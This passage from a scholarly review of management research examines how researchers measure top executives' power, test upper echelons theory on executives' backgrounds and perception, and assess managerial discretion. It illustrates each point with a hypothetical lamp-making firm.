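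Ke, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Top Management Team Power in China*, found a different check. Annual reports in many countries list executives alphabetically, but most listed Chinese firms don't, and directors told the researchers informally that the order reflects power. An executive ranked r-th of n therefore gets the score

power = 1 − (r − 1) / (n − 1),

so the second of five executives scores 0.75. Ke and colleagues then tested whether Finkelstein's dimensions, together with political connections, seniority and gender, predicted this score at 2,553 firms between 2005 and 2013. All seven together explained 49.5% of the variation, and structural power alone explained 44.6%.

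Part of this fit is automatic, because Chinese firms have to list directors before other executives and a board seat was one of the indicators of structural power. When Ke and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, the indicators explained 27% of the variation among executives with board seats and 22.5% among those without. They had also left out the chairman and the chief executive, who always come first, and including them raised the overall figure from 49.5% to 70.6%. Almost any indicator will put the chief executive at the top, so a validation that includes chief executives is weaker evidence than it seems that the indicators correctly rank other executives, such as the heads of sales and finance.

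The Chinese lists also show that a job title can be a poor guide to an executive's rank. About 20% of chief financial officers came first after the chairman and chief executive, but more than 27% came fifth or lower.

A harder problem is how to combine the dimensions. Suppose the lamp maker's head of sales is the founder's daughter and owns 20% of the shares. The head of finance owns none, but earns more, holds two titles and sits on the boards of two other companies. The head of sales has more ownership power, while the head of finance has more structural power and prestige. Nobody knows how many board seats give as much power as a fifth of the shares. Ke and colleagues consider this the most serious obstacle to building a single score from separate sources of power, and prefer the name order because it reflects how insiders have already weighed those sources.

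### The chief executive's share of the pay

Pay might solve the same problem, since powerful executives can presumably get more of it whatever the source of their power. In *The CEO Pay Slice*, Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2010) proposed dividing the chief executive's total pay, including shares and options, by the total pay of the top five executives. Because all five work for the same firm, differences in overall pay levels between firms don't distort the measure.

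If the top five executives were paid equally, the chief executive would receive 20% of their combined pay. In American public companies from 1993 to 2004, the chief executive's share, or pay slice, averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Two measures of formal position, whether the chief executive also chaired the board and whether any other executive sat on it, together explained only 0.9% of the variation. Bebchuk and colleagues take this as a sign that the pay slice reflects something about the chief executive's role that titles don't, but it could equally be a sign that the pay slice mostly measures something other than power.

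A chief executive's pay slice, or share of the top five executives' total pay, may be large for reasons other than power. The chief executive may be unusually able or have better offers elsewhere. The board may want a large prize at the top so that the other executives compete to win it, which economists call a tournament incentive. If more of the chief executive's pay comes in shares and options, the total may have to be higher to make up for the risk. The slice also depends on the other four executives' pay. Suppose a company pays its chief executive $700,000 and the next four $325,000 each, giving a slice of 35%. If the head of finance retires and a beginner takes the job for $125,000, the slice rises to 39%, although the chief executive's pay hasn't changed and their power may not have either.

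The pay slice also varies a lot from year to year. The rank correlation between consecutive years was only 0.44, even though the data excluded chief executives who had served part of a year. One large option grant can change the slice much faster than an executive's real influence is likely to change.

Some evidence suggests that a chief executive's large slice of the top team's pay reflects power. Chief executives with a large slice were less likely to lose their jobs after bad results and more likely to receive options priced at the lowest share price of the month. A board that thought its chief executive was brilliant might overlook a bad year, but that wouldn't explain the timing of the options. Bebchuk and colleagues warn, however, that a high slice may be right for a particular firm and doesn't show that the firm is badly governed.

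Outside the United States, pay can fail completely as a measure of power. Ke and colleagues cite research showing that almost 40% of chief executives at listed Chinese state-controlled firms receive no pay from the firm they run. Many are in effect government officials and care more about their next political post than about pay.

Later researchers have often combined indicators. *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure* uses an index of seven, including pay slice, tenure, share ownership and membership of the founding family. A single unusual option grant affects such an index less, but researchers must again decide how much weight to give each indicator.

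### Asking people and watching decisions

Ratings avoid the weighting problem because the people who work with an executive can take everything into account, including things that no annual report contains. Pearce (1995), in *A Structural Analysis of Dominant Coalitions in Small Banks*, used reports from 125 executives and directors at seven financial institutions to identify who belonged to each firm's dominant coalition. Members were more oriented toward the organization's internal affairs than nonmembers. Earlier research had also linked membership to how long directors had served relative to the chief executive, but Pearce found no significant difference on this measure. A study of seven small banks can't settle whether relative tenure reflects power in large corporations, where it is a common archival indicator, but it does give a reason to check that indicator against what insiders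 say.

Ratings are expensive to collect, and busy executives often don't reply. They also usually measure a person's general reputation for power, whereas a firm's revealed goals depend on who prevails in particular choices. *Power Comparability* applies Dahl's measure of power over particular decisions to boards of directors. Under this measure, a person's power over a decision is the difference that their action makes to the probability of the outcome.

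Suppose the lamp maker's board approved 18 of the 20 proposals that the head of finance supported, and 8 of the 20 that the head of finance opposed. The difference in approval rates is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which looks like a lot of influence. But someone who can guess what the board wants, and always recommends it, would score a perfect 1 without influencing anything. The measure also misses the power to keep a proposal from being made, as did the questionnaires that Clegg criticized.

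Influence may also vary with the occasion. *Dominant Coalitions Directing Acquisitions* describes executives forming coalitions when a firm's performance falls short of its aspirations or exceeds them, so different executives may decide on acquisitions in good and bad years. A single power score for each executive averages over these differences. Archival indicators are the least direct of these measures, but most large studies rely on them because researchers can't readily collect the others for hundreds of firms.

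### What weighting by power changes

Once each executive has a power weight, a researcher can use the weights to average a characteristic, such as tenure, across the team. If executive i has characteristic xᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the team's weighted average is the sum of wᵢxᵢ.

Take three executives who have been with the lamp maker for 2, 10 and 18 years. The ordinary average is 10 years. If their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is

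0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 18 = 5.2 years.

A researcher who expects long-serving executives to stick to old strategies would predict caution from the first figure and more change from the second. Less extreme weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give an average of 7.6 years, so an error in the weights would also distort the prediction. The calculation also assumes that executives compromise in proportion to their power. If the newcomer overrules the other two, the relevant figure is the newcomer's own tenure of 2 years.

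Weighting team members by power improved predictions of diversification and acquisitions in Finkelstein's study. Firms dominated by finance executives were more diversified and made more expensive acquisitions. Ke and colleagues expected chief financial officers (CFOs) with accounting backgrounds to choose safer investments, and so to have less need to write down the value of the firm's long-lived assets later. The data supported this only for CFOs with enough power.

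Pitcher and Smith (2001), in *Top Management Team Heterogeneity*, argue that studies that ignore power get erratic results. They spent eight years studying the top teams of one global financial services corporation. Large statistical studies usually infer how differently executives think from differences in their age, tenure, industry experience and functional background. Pitcher and Smith could compare these proxies with the actual differences in thinking. Some proxies were more accurate than others, but power distorted all of them.

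The lamp maker's team, for example, might include an engineer, an accountant, a salesperson and a lawyer, aged from 35 to 64, and look extremely diverse on paper. If the engineer makes every important decision, the firm will behave as if one engineer ran it. Pitcher and Smith think such problems help explain why studies of team diversity have often produced inconsistent results or none. Their evidence comes from a single corporation, so it shows that power can make the proxies misleading, but not how often this happens.

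### Executives with the same background and different jobs

Weighting by power assumes that people with the same background have the same preferences and differ only in their influence. Jensen and Zajac (2004) tested this assumption in *Corporate Elites and Corporate Strategy*, using a random sample of 200 Fortune 500 firms followed from 1985 to 1995. They counted directors whose careers had been mainly in finance, accounting or law, and split the count by position. They included outside directors only if they were executives at other industrial firms.

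| Finance background | Estimated effect on yearly spending on acquisitions |
|---|---|
| Each director, regardless of position | About $40 million less |
| The chief executive | About $103 million more |
| Each other director | About $53 million less |

These effects are large, given that the average firm spent about $105 million a year on acquisitions. A reader who saw only the combined figure would have concluded that finance people dislike acquisitions, the opposite of what one would expect from Fligstein's history. The estimate for chief executives is rather imprecise, and it passes the usual test of statistical significance only because Jensen and Zajac had predicted its direction. The difference between chief executives and other directors is clearer.

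Diversification into unrelated industries showed the same split. When the coefficients are converted to odds, firms with a finance chief executive had almost four times the odds of being highly diversified, while each additional finance director in another position roughly halved the odds. For diversification into related businesses, finance chief executives again had a strong positive effect, but the other finance directors had no clear effect.

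Jensen and Zajac attribute the split to the incentives of each position. A chief executive gets prestige from running a bigger firm, and some safety, because their career and wealth depend heavily on one company. Outside directors are supposed to protect shareholders, who can spread their own risk by buying shares in other companies. Surprisingly, the other executives on the board behaved more like outside directors than like the chief executive. Highly diversified firms with finance chief executives did no better for shareholders than other highly diversified firms, which suggests that these chief executives liked diversification and weren't simply better at it.

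Weighting executives by power can't correct this kind of mistake, because a weight changes how much the finance director's vote counts relative to the chief executive's, not whether it is for or against an acquisition. Jensen and Zajac also controlled for two indicators of the chief executive's power, chairing the board and length of board service relative to the other members, and the split remained. They recommend analyzing the positions separately or, if that isn't possible, going back to studying the chief executive alone.

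### When success comes before power

Success can also raise most of these indicators. Suppose the lamp maker's head of sales happens to be in the job when a hotel chain orders 100,000 lamps. Within two years the head of sales has a raise, the title of executive vice president and a seat on the board of the local museum. A researcher who measures power at that point will find high structural power, high prestige and rising sales, and may conclude that a powerful head of sales pushed the firm toward growth. Ratings by colleagues have the same weakness, because knowing about the hotel order can influence them.

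A firm's recent performance is most likely to affect three indicators of power: pay, titles and outside board seats. It doesn't affect who founded the firm, and an executive's degree usually dates from long before the decisions in question.

Bebchuk and colleagues found that a larger pay slice went with a lower Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. A slice one standard deviation larger went with a Q about 0.06 lower the following year. When they controlled for the firm's previous value and compared each firm with itself over time, the relationship became weaker but stayed negative.

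If success raised the chief executive's pay slice, the relationship between pay slice and firm value should have been positive, so that form of reverse causation can't explain the result, though others might. A firm in trouble may need to offer a lot to attract a chief executive who can rescue it, and may be unable to attract good people for the other four jobs. Its pay slice would then be high because its value was low. Measuring the pay slice a year earlier doesn't rule this out, since a firm's troubles often last longer than a year.

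## How executives' experience is thought to shape strategy

Measures of power show whose preferences count in a firm, but not what they are. In *Upper Echelons*, Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed that researchers could partly predict a firm's strategy and performance from the backgrounds of its top managers. This went against the leading theories of the time. According to Bekos and Chari, some theorists thought organizations were too inert and too constrained by their environment for managers to matter much, while others derived strategy from the economics of the industry.

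### From too much information to a choice

The theory starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people know too little and calculate too poorly to find the best option in a complicated situation. Top executives face more information than anyone could take in, much of it ambiguous, so they rely on what they bring to the job, which Hambrick and Mason divided into a cognitive base and values. The cognitive base is an executive's knowledge and assumptions about future events, the available options and their consequences. Values are the principles the executive uses to rank those options and consequences.

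Together these work as a filter with three stages:

1. Limited field of vision: executives direct their attention to only part of what is going on.
2. Selective perception: they take in only some of what lies within that field.
3. Interpretation: they give a meaning to what they have taken in.

Suppose a production specialist runs the lamp maker, and orders fall by 10%. She walks through the factory every morning but hasn't visited a store in a year, so she has never seen that competitors' lamps now have dimmers. The monthly report mentions that customers are returning more lamps, but she skims that page and studies the one on overtime. She does notice the fall in orders, but she takes it to mean that the lamps cost too much, so she buys an automated production line.

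The chief executive never weighed low costs against new features, because a lamp with a dimmer never came up as an option. An observer would still infer that the firm prefers low costs. If the filter works as Hambrick and Mason thought, the goals an observer infers from a firm's choices partly reflect what its executives failed to see, not only what they wanted.

### What background is supposed to predict

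Bekos and Chari summarize the main predictions, some of which later researchers refined:

| Characteristic | What it is supposed to indicate | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Willingness to take risks and accept change | More strategic change, more research |
| Career in production or accounting | Concern with efficiency | Improvements to existing operations |
| Career in marketing or product development | Interest in growth | Innovation |
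| Long tenure in the firm | Attachment to the way things are | Less change |
| More education | Ability to handle complex and ambiguous information | Innovation, readiness to change |
| A team with mixed backgrounds | A wider range of views | Better decisions on unfamiliar problems, but more conflict |

Hambrick and Mason also included social origins and wealth. They expected managers from poorer backgrounds to seek recognition, for example by buying other companies. Later researchers expected managers with large shareholdings to favor investments that pay off in the long run. These predictions concern motives more than perception.

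Some of the characteristics, such as age and tenure, are hard to separate. If a 60-year-old who has spent thirty years at the lamp maker resists new models, we can't tell whether his age or his tenure is responsible. The prediction about mixed teams allows for both better and worse decisions, so researchers can test it only if they specify beforehand how unfamiliar the problem is and how much conflict the team can stand.

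Hambrick and Mason thought the whole top team's characteristics would predict strategy better than the chief executive's alone, because chief executives share decisions with colleagues. If two lamp makers both had chief executives from production, but one worked with three former salespeople and the other with three engineers, we would expect the firms to choose different strategies.

### Why researchers use age and careers as proxies

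The theory is about knowledge, values and perception, but researchers mostly study age, tenure and job history. One reason is that few chief executives will sit for a psychological test, whereas anyone can look up their careers in a directory, and another researcher can check the result. As Stimpert and Duhaime (2008) recount in *How Influential is Experience?*, Hambrick and Mason admitted that this bypassed some complex psychology, but argued that later studies could examine it if background turned out to matter. According to *Constructs and Construct Measurement in Upper Echelons Research*, researchers have since published hundreds of studies, many of which use background as a proxy for psychology.

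For the proxy to work, three claims must hold:

1. Executives with the same kind of background have a similar outlook, which differs from other executives' outlook.
2. This outlook affects what they notice and how they interpret it.
3. What they notice and how they interpret it affects what the firm does.

Even if all three claims are true, the link between background and strategy may be weak. Suppose that each step has a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for research of this kind, and that background affects strategy in no other way. In a simple linear model the correlations multiply, so the overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and background explains less than 2% of the variation in strategy. Background and strategy may also be correlated even if all three claims are false, if boards choose executives to suit the strategy. So the steps are worth testing separately.

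### What managers notice in the same case

The classic test of whether experience filters what executives notice predates upper echelons theory. In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 middle managers a long case about a steel company and asked what problem its new president should deal with first. According to O'Reilly's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, 83% of the sales executives named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29% of the others. These figures amount to 5 out of 6 and 5 out of 17. If the ten managers who chose sales had been distributed at random among the 23, at least five would have been sales executives about 3% of the time. The result is therefore probably not due to chance, but the sample is very small.

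The cause of the study's result is also unclear. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, treat the study as an example of how the division of labor directs attention, with people noticing what their jobs require them to notice. The managers in the study still worked in their departments, so their current jobs could explain the result. Hambrick and Mason's theory requires a stronger effect, in which a sales executive who becomes chief executive, and is now responsible for the factory too, still sees sales problems first.

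Thirty years later, James Walsh ran a broader version of the study in *Selectivity and selective perception*. He recorded managers' entire work histories, not just their current departments, measured their beliefs, and used three indexes of how they processed information about an ill-defined problem. The simple pattern did not reappear, and Walsh concluded that his managers were not "simple-minded information processors".

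Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) systematically repeated both studies in *The selective perception of managers revisited* and traced the disagreement to the procedures. Managers who were encouraged to identify more problems perceived more broadly. This makes the two results compatible, but leaves open which procedure is more like an executive's work. Dearborn and Simon's question seems closer when the lamp maker's chief executive has an hour to decide what to fix first, while Walsh's seems closer when she spends two days with colleagues listing everything that could go wrong.

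Beyer and colleagues also found that experience in an area was mostly negatively related to what managers perceived, which they called "selective imperception". On this account, a career in production may make a chief executive overlook other problems, such as the missing dimmers, more than it makes her notice factory problems. Walsh and others had expected managers' beliefs to explain the connection between their experience and their perception, but they did not.

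Evidence from people who run firms is less favorable to the theory. In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, a field study of top executives, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that experience in a functional area did not affect which changes the executives perceived in their firms' environments.

Stimpert and Duhaime tested the first of the three claims. They asked the chief executives of 915 large American companies to rate 24 policies for managing a diversified firm, such as judging every business mainly by financial criteria, and 174 replied. The answers fell into three groups of beliefs. Some chief executives wanted closely related businesses that share factories and customers, some relied on brands and new products, and some relied on financial targets. None of these beliefs was associated with a background in finance, accounting or law, or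 with a career spent mostly at headquarters.

This is a serious problem for Fligstein's account, in which finance executives bring a financial view of the firm with them. It is less of a problem for Hambrick and Mason's 1984 theory, which places production and marketing executives on opposite sides, with accounting next to production. Stimpert and Duhaime put production and marketing executives in the same group, so differences between the two could have canceled out.

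A companion study, *Managerial cognition and strategic decision making in diversified firms*, found that the same three kinds of belief were associated with how much firms diversified, what they sold off and how much they spent on research. So executives' beliefs seem to be related to strategy even where they aren't related to their careers. But the survey can't show that the beliefs came first. A chief executive who inherited a dozen unrelated businesses may have come to believe in financial targets because little else would work.

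Stimpert and Duhaime suggest that functional knowledge matters less once somebody becomes a general manager. Someone who has made five acquisitions as chief executive has probably learned more about acquisitions from making them than from a first job in accounting. Long careers in several fields, which Kecht and colleagues found to be increasingly common, should further weaken the link between executives' functional backgrounds and strategy.

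### Executives under pressure

By 2007, when Hambrick restated the theory, he and others had added conditions under which executives' outlook should have a stronger influence on their choices. One is managerial discretion, because executives without room to act can't put their outlook into practice. Another is executive job demands, meaning how difficult or challenging an executive finds the job. Hambrick, Finkelstein and Ann Mooney introduced this concept in *Executive job demands* (2005). Zhu, Jia and Li (2022), in *Executive Job Demands and Firm Innovation*, note that Hambrick regarded it as one of the most important in the theory.

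The reasoning is that executives with little time take mental shortcuts and do what has worked for them before, so their choices should closely reflect their background. Those with more time can study the situation and should make choices that fit the facts better. One implication for shareholders, as Business Journal's *Intense Job Demands Hinder Executive Performance* reported, is that strict board oversight, threats of quick dismissal and pay that depends heavily on results may make executives perform worse. If the lamp maker's board gives its chief executive six months to restore profits, she may fall back on her background and buy the automatic line.

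But a chief executive in a hurry could also take a shortcut that doesn't draw on her own experience, such as copying the largest competitor. The firm's strategy would then reflect little of her career.

Lo, Brahm and colleagues (2021), in *Managing with Style?*, tested part of the argument with direct measures of attention. They surveyed 126 department managers at a Japanese retailer, who divided their time between selling and servicing tasks, and 61 sales managers at a Chilean drinks company, who divided theirs between beer and soft drinks. Each manager reported how much experience they had in each area, how many hours they spent on it, and how much time stress they were under.

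Managers under high time stress concentrated on the area they knew better, as Hambrick would expect. Under low stress, they gave more attention to the area they knew less well, whereas he would expect the original tendency to fade rather than reverse.

Lo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a manager's knowledge of task i is

ωᵢ = Tᵢ + tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is expertise and tᵢ is attention, and total attention is limited. Managers depart from the standard plan only if they know enough to do so with confidence. To simplify the model, suppose this takes 10 units of knowledge, and a manager has 7 in beer and 3 in soft drinks. With 3 units of attention to spend, she should spend them all on beer, which brings her to 10. On soft drinks they would bring her only to 6, and she would have to stick to the plan anyway. With 10 units of attention, she should spend 3 on beer and 7 on soft drinks,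 which gets her to 10 in both. A preference for familiar work can therefore be a sensible use of scarce time and not a bias.

Sales figures for 32 months support the survey. Managers with more experience in beer sold relatively more beer in hot months, when demand rose and the sales force stayed about the same size, but not in cooler months. Much of the difference in experience came from the company's mergers of its separate beer and soft-drink sales forces, so managers probably hadn't simply chosen the product they liked.

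Lo and colleagues studied middle managers whose two tasks were about equally important to the company, which is rarely true of the problems a chief executive faces. Still, the reversal could help explain why researchers so often find no effect of experience. When Lo and colleagues ignored time stress, expertise had little correlation with attention, because the opposite patterns among busy and relaxed managers canceled out. A survey that mixes busy and relaxed chief executives could miss a real effect of experience in the same way.

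### The black box

Perhaps the best-known criticism of proxies comes from Lawrence (1997), who argued in *The Black Box of Organizational Demography* that researchers correlate a background characteristic with an outcome and then explain the link with vague concepts they never measure. When she spelled out the explanations behind some simple findings, she found several theories that could not all be true and that had only weak support from earlier research.

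The finding that long-serving chief executives change strategy less has several possible explanations. Bekos and Chari mention two, emotional and political resistance to change. The lamp maker's chief executive of fifteen years may be fond of the old models, or he may have promised the head of production that they will stay. He may also have made all the changes he wanted in his first five years. Or the firm may have kept him because the old models still sell, in which case his tenure is a result of the strategy. Each explanation implies something different about what would happen if he left, but a correlation between tenure and change can't be used to tell them apart.

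One reply is that science has to start with something observable. Bekos and Chari cite the psychologist Karl Weick's point that findings accumulate more easily when researchers define their concepts by observable indicators. This is a fair defense of the first studies and of forecasting what a firm will do, but a much weaker one of the claim that executives' outlook explains the firm's goals. Hambrick later wrote in an encyclopedia entry on the theory that dozens of studies had confirmed its basic logic, but a study that measures only executives' backgrounds and firms' outcomes can't confirm the steps in between.

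The better reply is to measure those steps. Pelled (1999) did this for ordinary work groups in *Exploring the Black Box* by studying conflict as a link between diversity and performance. For top teams, Theresa Cho and Hambrick (2006) used airlines' letters to shareholders to track how executives' attention shifted after US airline deregulation. They found that attention explained part of the link between a team's background and its airline's change of strategy. The letters are a rough measure of attention, since executives write them to impress investors and often have help.

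In *What Changes After Women Enter Top Management Teams?*, Corinne Post, Boris Lokshin and Christophe Boone compared the top teams of 163 multinational companies before and after women joined them. The teams became more open to change and less willing to take risks, and their firms relied less on acquisitions and more on their own research. Following the same firms over time makes it easier to see whether the teams' thinking changed along with strategy, but a board that wants a new direction may also be more willing to appoint women.

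Other researchers study executives' personality instead of their background. Bromiley and Rau (2016), in *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*, reviewed 149 articles from about ten years and found an "explosion" of work on chief executives' personalities, including narcissism, overconfidence and humility, but much less on how executives think. Personality is closer to what the theory is about, but researchers still often have to infer it from indirect evidence. Arijit Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), for example, judged chief executives' narcissism partly by the size of their photographs in annual reports and by their pay compared with that of the second-best-paid executive. This pay comparison closely resembles the pay slice that Bebchuk and colleagues used to study power, so a high value could mean that a chief executive is narcissistic,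 powerful or both.

Researchers have also kept proposing more mechanisms. *How and Why Top Executives Influence Innovation* (2025), a review of more than 100 articles, sorts them into four categories (motivations, cognitions, leadership behaviors and influences) and eleven subcategories. If a young chief executive doubles the lamp maker's research budget, she may see opportunities that her older colleagues miss. But career interest alone could also explain her decision, since she has twenty-five years of salary ahead of her and may expect a growing firm to help her get a better job.

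## When top executives have the discretion to shape strategy

A chief executive may be unable to act on what she notices or believes. Organization theorists were arguing about this before Hambrick and Mason wrote. The British scholar John Child claimed in 1972 that a firm's dominant coalition has "strategic choice", meaning it can change the firm's structure, decide which markets to compete in and alter the standards by which it judges performance. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, two American sociologists, argued in 1977 that inertia leaves managers little room to act. A firm can't easily put its machines and staff to another use, and laws and costs make it hard to enter or leave an industry. In their view, industries change largely through selection, as firms that no longer fit their environment fail and others replace them.

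In *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, Astley and Van de Ven (1983) counted strategic choice and natural selection among four basic views of organizations. These views differ partly in whether they assume that people choose what they do or that circumstances determine it.

The dispute matters for revealed goals because selection can produce a pattern that looks like a choice. Suppose cheap imports put fifteen of a country's twenty lamp makers out of business, and the five survivors had always made lamps for hospitals. Someone studying the industry afterwards might conclude that its executives had decided to pursue hospitals, although none of them had changed anything.

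### Where discretion comes from

Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed in 1987 that both sides could be right, but about different firms. They called the range of actions open to an executive **managerial discretion**. Where it is wide, the executives' outlook should show in the firm's strategy, and where it is narrow, the strategy should mostly reflect the constraints. Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015), in *Managerial Discretion*, review the theory and 45 studies that put it to use. The main factors are these:

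| Source | Widens discretion | Narrows discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Products that differ between competitors, a growing market, unstable demand | A few dominant firms, regulation, powerful suppliers or customers |
| Organization | Spare cash, unused borrowing capacity, available talent | Size, age, a strong culture, heavy investment in plant, powerful insiders who like things as they are |
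| Executive | Tolerance for ambiguity, belief in one's control over events, ability to handle complexity, a power base | Commitment to the status quo |

At a gas utility whose regulator sets its prices and whose pipes will stay in the ground for another forty years, the chief executive can decide how fast to replace old pipes, but she can't double the price or stop supplying a village that is unprofitable to serve. The chief executive of a software firm can drop a product in March and sell a different one to different customers by autumn. If the two swapped jobs, the gas company would probably go on much as before, because its revealed goal, a reliable supply at an approved price, comes mostly from the regulator.

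Few firms are this clear-cut. Wangrow and colleagues point out that Google and Microsoft have plenty of spare resources, but also bureaucracies that probably hold their executives back. The theory has no rule for deciding which matters more.

### Long-serving teams in three industries

In 1990 Finkelstein and Hambrick tested the idea on 100 firms in computers, chemicals and natural gas distribution, which they treated as high-, medium- and low-discretion industries. They expected top teams with long tenure to stick to their strategies and follow industry norms. They measured how little each firm's resource allocation changed over time (persistence) and how close its strategy and performance were to the industry average (conformity).

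As the theory predicts, teams with longer tenure had more persistent and more conventional strategies, and both associations were stronger in computers than in the other two industries. The performance results fit the theory less well. Longer tenure went with performance closer to the industry average in computers, but further from it in chemicals. Lower discretion should weaken the association, but it isn't obvious why it would reverse it.

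The design also has only one industry at each level of discretion. Computer firms around 1980 differed from gas distributors in many other ways, such as being younger and growing faster, and any of these differences could explain why tenure mattered more in computer firms.

A better test compares the same industry before and after its constraints change. According to Wangrow and colleagues, Goll, Johnson and Rasheed did this in 2008 with American airlines, which the government deregulated in the late 1970s. The characteristics of an airline's top team were related to its strategy after deregulation but not before. Better-educated executives, for instance, put more emphasis on making their airline different from its competitors. Deregulation also brought in new airlines and executives, so more discretion is not the only possible explanation. But the comparison at least avoids the differences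 between computer firms and gas companies.

In another study of the airline industry, Peteraf and Reed (2007) found that regulation had pushed executives to spend wastefully on meals and other amenities, and that they chose more efficient strategies once it ended. A passenger in the regulated years might have mistaken this spending for one of the airlines' main goals.

Quigley and Hambrick (2012) found similar evidence about constraints inside the firm. They studied new chief executives whose predecessors stayed on as chair of the board. These firms moved less money between activities, sold fewer businesses and lost fewer senior executives. All three increased in the first year after the predecessor left. A board that is happy with the old strategy may well keep the old chief executive as chair, which would explain the lack of change at first. The later increase is harder to explain this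 way, unless the board also timed the predecessor's departure to suit a new plan.

### Rating industries and countries

Most researchers can't wait for a deregulation, so they need to measure discretion directly. Hambrick and Abrahamson (1995), in *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, asked a panel of academics to rate managerial discretion in a range of industries. The academics' ratings agreed closely with one another and strongly with those of a panel of security analysts, who judge companies for investors.

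Hambrick and Abrahamson then compared the ratings for 17 industries with industry statistics. Industries got higher ratings if their markets were growing or their firms spent a lot on research and advertising, and lower ratings if they needed a lot of capital. But regulation and unstable demand, both on the 1987 list, were unrelated to the ratings. This suggests that the gas utility's investment in pipes may limit its chief executive more than regulation does. With only 17 industries, though, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of regulation, and the airline studies suggest there is one. Twenty years later, Wangrow and colleagues noted that nobody had repeated the exercise, although many researchers were still using versions of its measure.

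Crossland and Hambrick (2011), in *Differences in managerial discretion across countries*, extended the idea to 15 countries, again with ratings from a panel of experts. They considered seven national institutions, and Saeed, Alasadi and colleagues (2024), in *Top management team attributes and corporate entrepreneurship*, explain why each should give executives more room:

- **Tolerance of uncertainty:** people put up with unusual and risky decisions.
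- **Individualism:** people accept that one person may decide alone.
- **Power distance:** people defer to those in authority.
- **Cultural looseness:** society enforces its norms weakly.
- **Dispersed ownership:** no single shareholder is in a position to object.
- **Common-law legal origin:** the law puts shareholders' interests first, which may leave executives freer to take risks.
- **Employer flexibility:** firms can hire, move and dismiss staff easily.

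In a country where every layoff needs a court's approval, the lamp maker would find it slow and expensive to switch from long production runs to small batches, whatever its chief executive preferred.

Crossland and Hambrick found that chief executives had more impact on performance in countries with higher discretion ratings. The ratings fully accounted for the link between tolerance of uncertainty and this impact, and partly accounted for the links with individualism, looseness, dispersed ownership and legal origin. But the effects of so many institutions are difficult to separate with 15 countries, especially as several tend to occur together. The United States, for example, is individualistic and has common law and dispersed ownership.

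Boards seem to consider chief executives' discretion when assigning blame. In a study of six countries, Crossland and Chen (2013) found that chief executives were most likely to lose their jobs over poor results in the United States and least likely in Japan, and that such dismissals were more common where executives had more discretion.

### A result in the wrong direction

If discretion works as Hambrick and Finkelstein thought, the characteristics of top teams should matter most in small firms, which have fewer fixed routines, and in countries that place few constraints on executives. Saeed and colleagues tested both predictions in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 57 samples and 128 estimates of the relationship between top teams and corporate entrepreneurship, by which they mean innovation, new ventures and the renewal of a firm's strategy.

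Overall, entrepreneurship correlated most strongly with the team's entrepreneurial skills and experience (0.53, after correction for measurement error) and with an inspiring style of leadership (0.44). The correlation with team size was 0.18, with diversity 0.08 and with tenure 0.01. The 0.53 should be read with some caution because some of the studies behind it measured executives' alertness to opportunities, which is close to what entrepreneurship means.

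Firm size made no clear difference to the overall relationship. When Saeed and colleagues analyzed each characteristic separately, size mattered only for general education and experience. They count this as support for their prediction, but they coded small firms as 1 and the coefficient was negative (−0.08), so education and experience mattered more in large firms.

The characteristics of top teams were more strongly related to entrepreneurship in countries where executives had less discretion (a coefficient of −0.067), the opposite of what the theory suggests. This held separately for team size, tenure, and general education and experience, and less certainly for entrepreneurial skills.

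Saeed and colleagues suggest that executives in low-discretion countries have to build agreement, and that this helps ideas from middle managers and other employees to succeed. A team's abilities could then matter more, so constraints would reduce what executives can do but increase the differences between them. If the lamp maker needs its union's consent to start a new product line, only a team that is good at winning consent will get the line, while any team will get it in a country where nobody's consent is necessary.

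However, Saeed and colleagues had proposed two opposite hypotheses about national discretion, so any clear result would have supported one of them. They also had only a few country groups. Other meta-analyses they cite are inconclusive. Overconfident executives took more strategic risks where national discretion was high, as the original theory predicts, but national discretion did not significantly change how top teams affected corporate social responsibility.

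### Inferring discretion from its effects

Some researchers measure discretion by the variety it is supposed to produce. In *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997) compared the wording of firms' letters to shareholders in 14 industries with widely different discretion ratings. The letters were less alike in industries with more discretion. This was a fair test because the ratings and the letters were separate evidence. But Keegan and Kabanoff (2008) then used the similarity of firms' attention as their measure of discretion. That measure can't be used to test whether discretion makes executives' attention more varied, because the answer is yes by definition.

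In 2004, Hambrick, Finkelstein and two colleagues found that steel firms had diverged over forty years in their spending on plant, advertising and research. They treated this as a sign that executives had gained discretion, and they reported similar results for 18 other industries.

To see the problem, suppose that a firm's strategy S, say its spending on plant, is the sum of what its circumstances require, C, and what its executives add by choice, E. If C and E are unrelated, then across an industry

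Var(S) = Var(C) + Var(E),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much firms differ. Say that Var(S) rises from 10 to 20. Executives' choices may have become more varied, with Var(E) going from 2 to 12 while Var(C) stays at 8. Or Var(E) may have stayed at 2 while firms' circumstances diverged, with Var(C) going from 8 to 18. In steel, newcomers that melted scrap in electric furnaces needed much less plant than the old mills that started from iron ore. Their arrival would have increased the variance even if no executive at an old mill had gained any freedom at all, and it would have fitted Hannan and Freeman's account at least as well as Child's.

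Chief executives who are free to choose their own strategies may all copy the market leader. A researcher who looked only at their strategies would wrongly conclude that they had no choice.

A subtler circle involves the CEO effect, the share of variation in an outcome that researchers attribute to who is chief executive. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) partly validated a new way of estimating it by showing that it gave results closer to what accepted theory predicts for low-, medium- and high-discretion industries. Wangrow and colleagues count the same study as support for the theory. (Wasserman, Anand and Nohria found in 2010 that chief executives mattered more where opportunities were scarce.)

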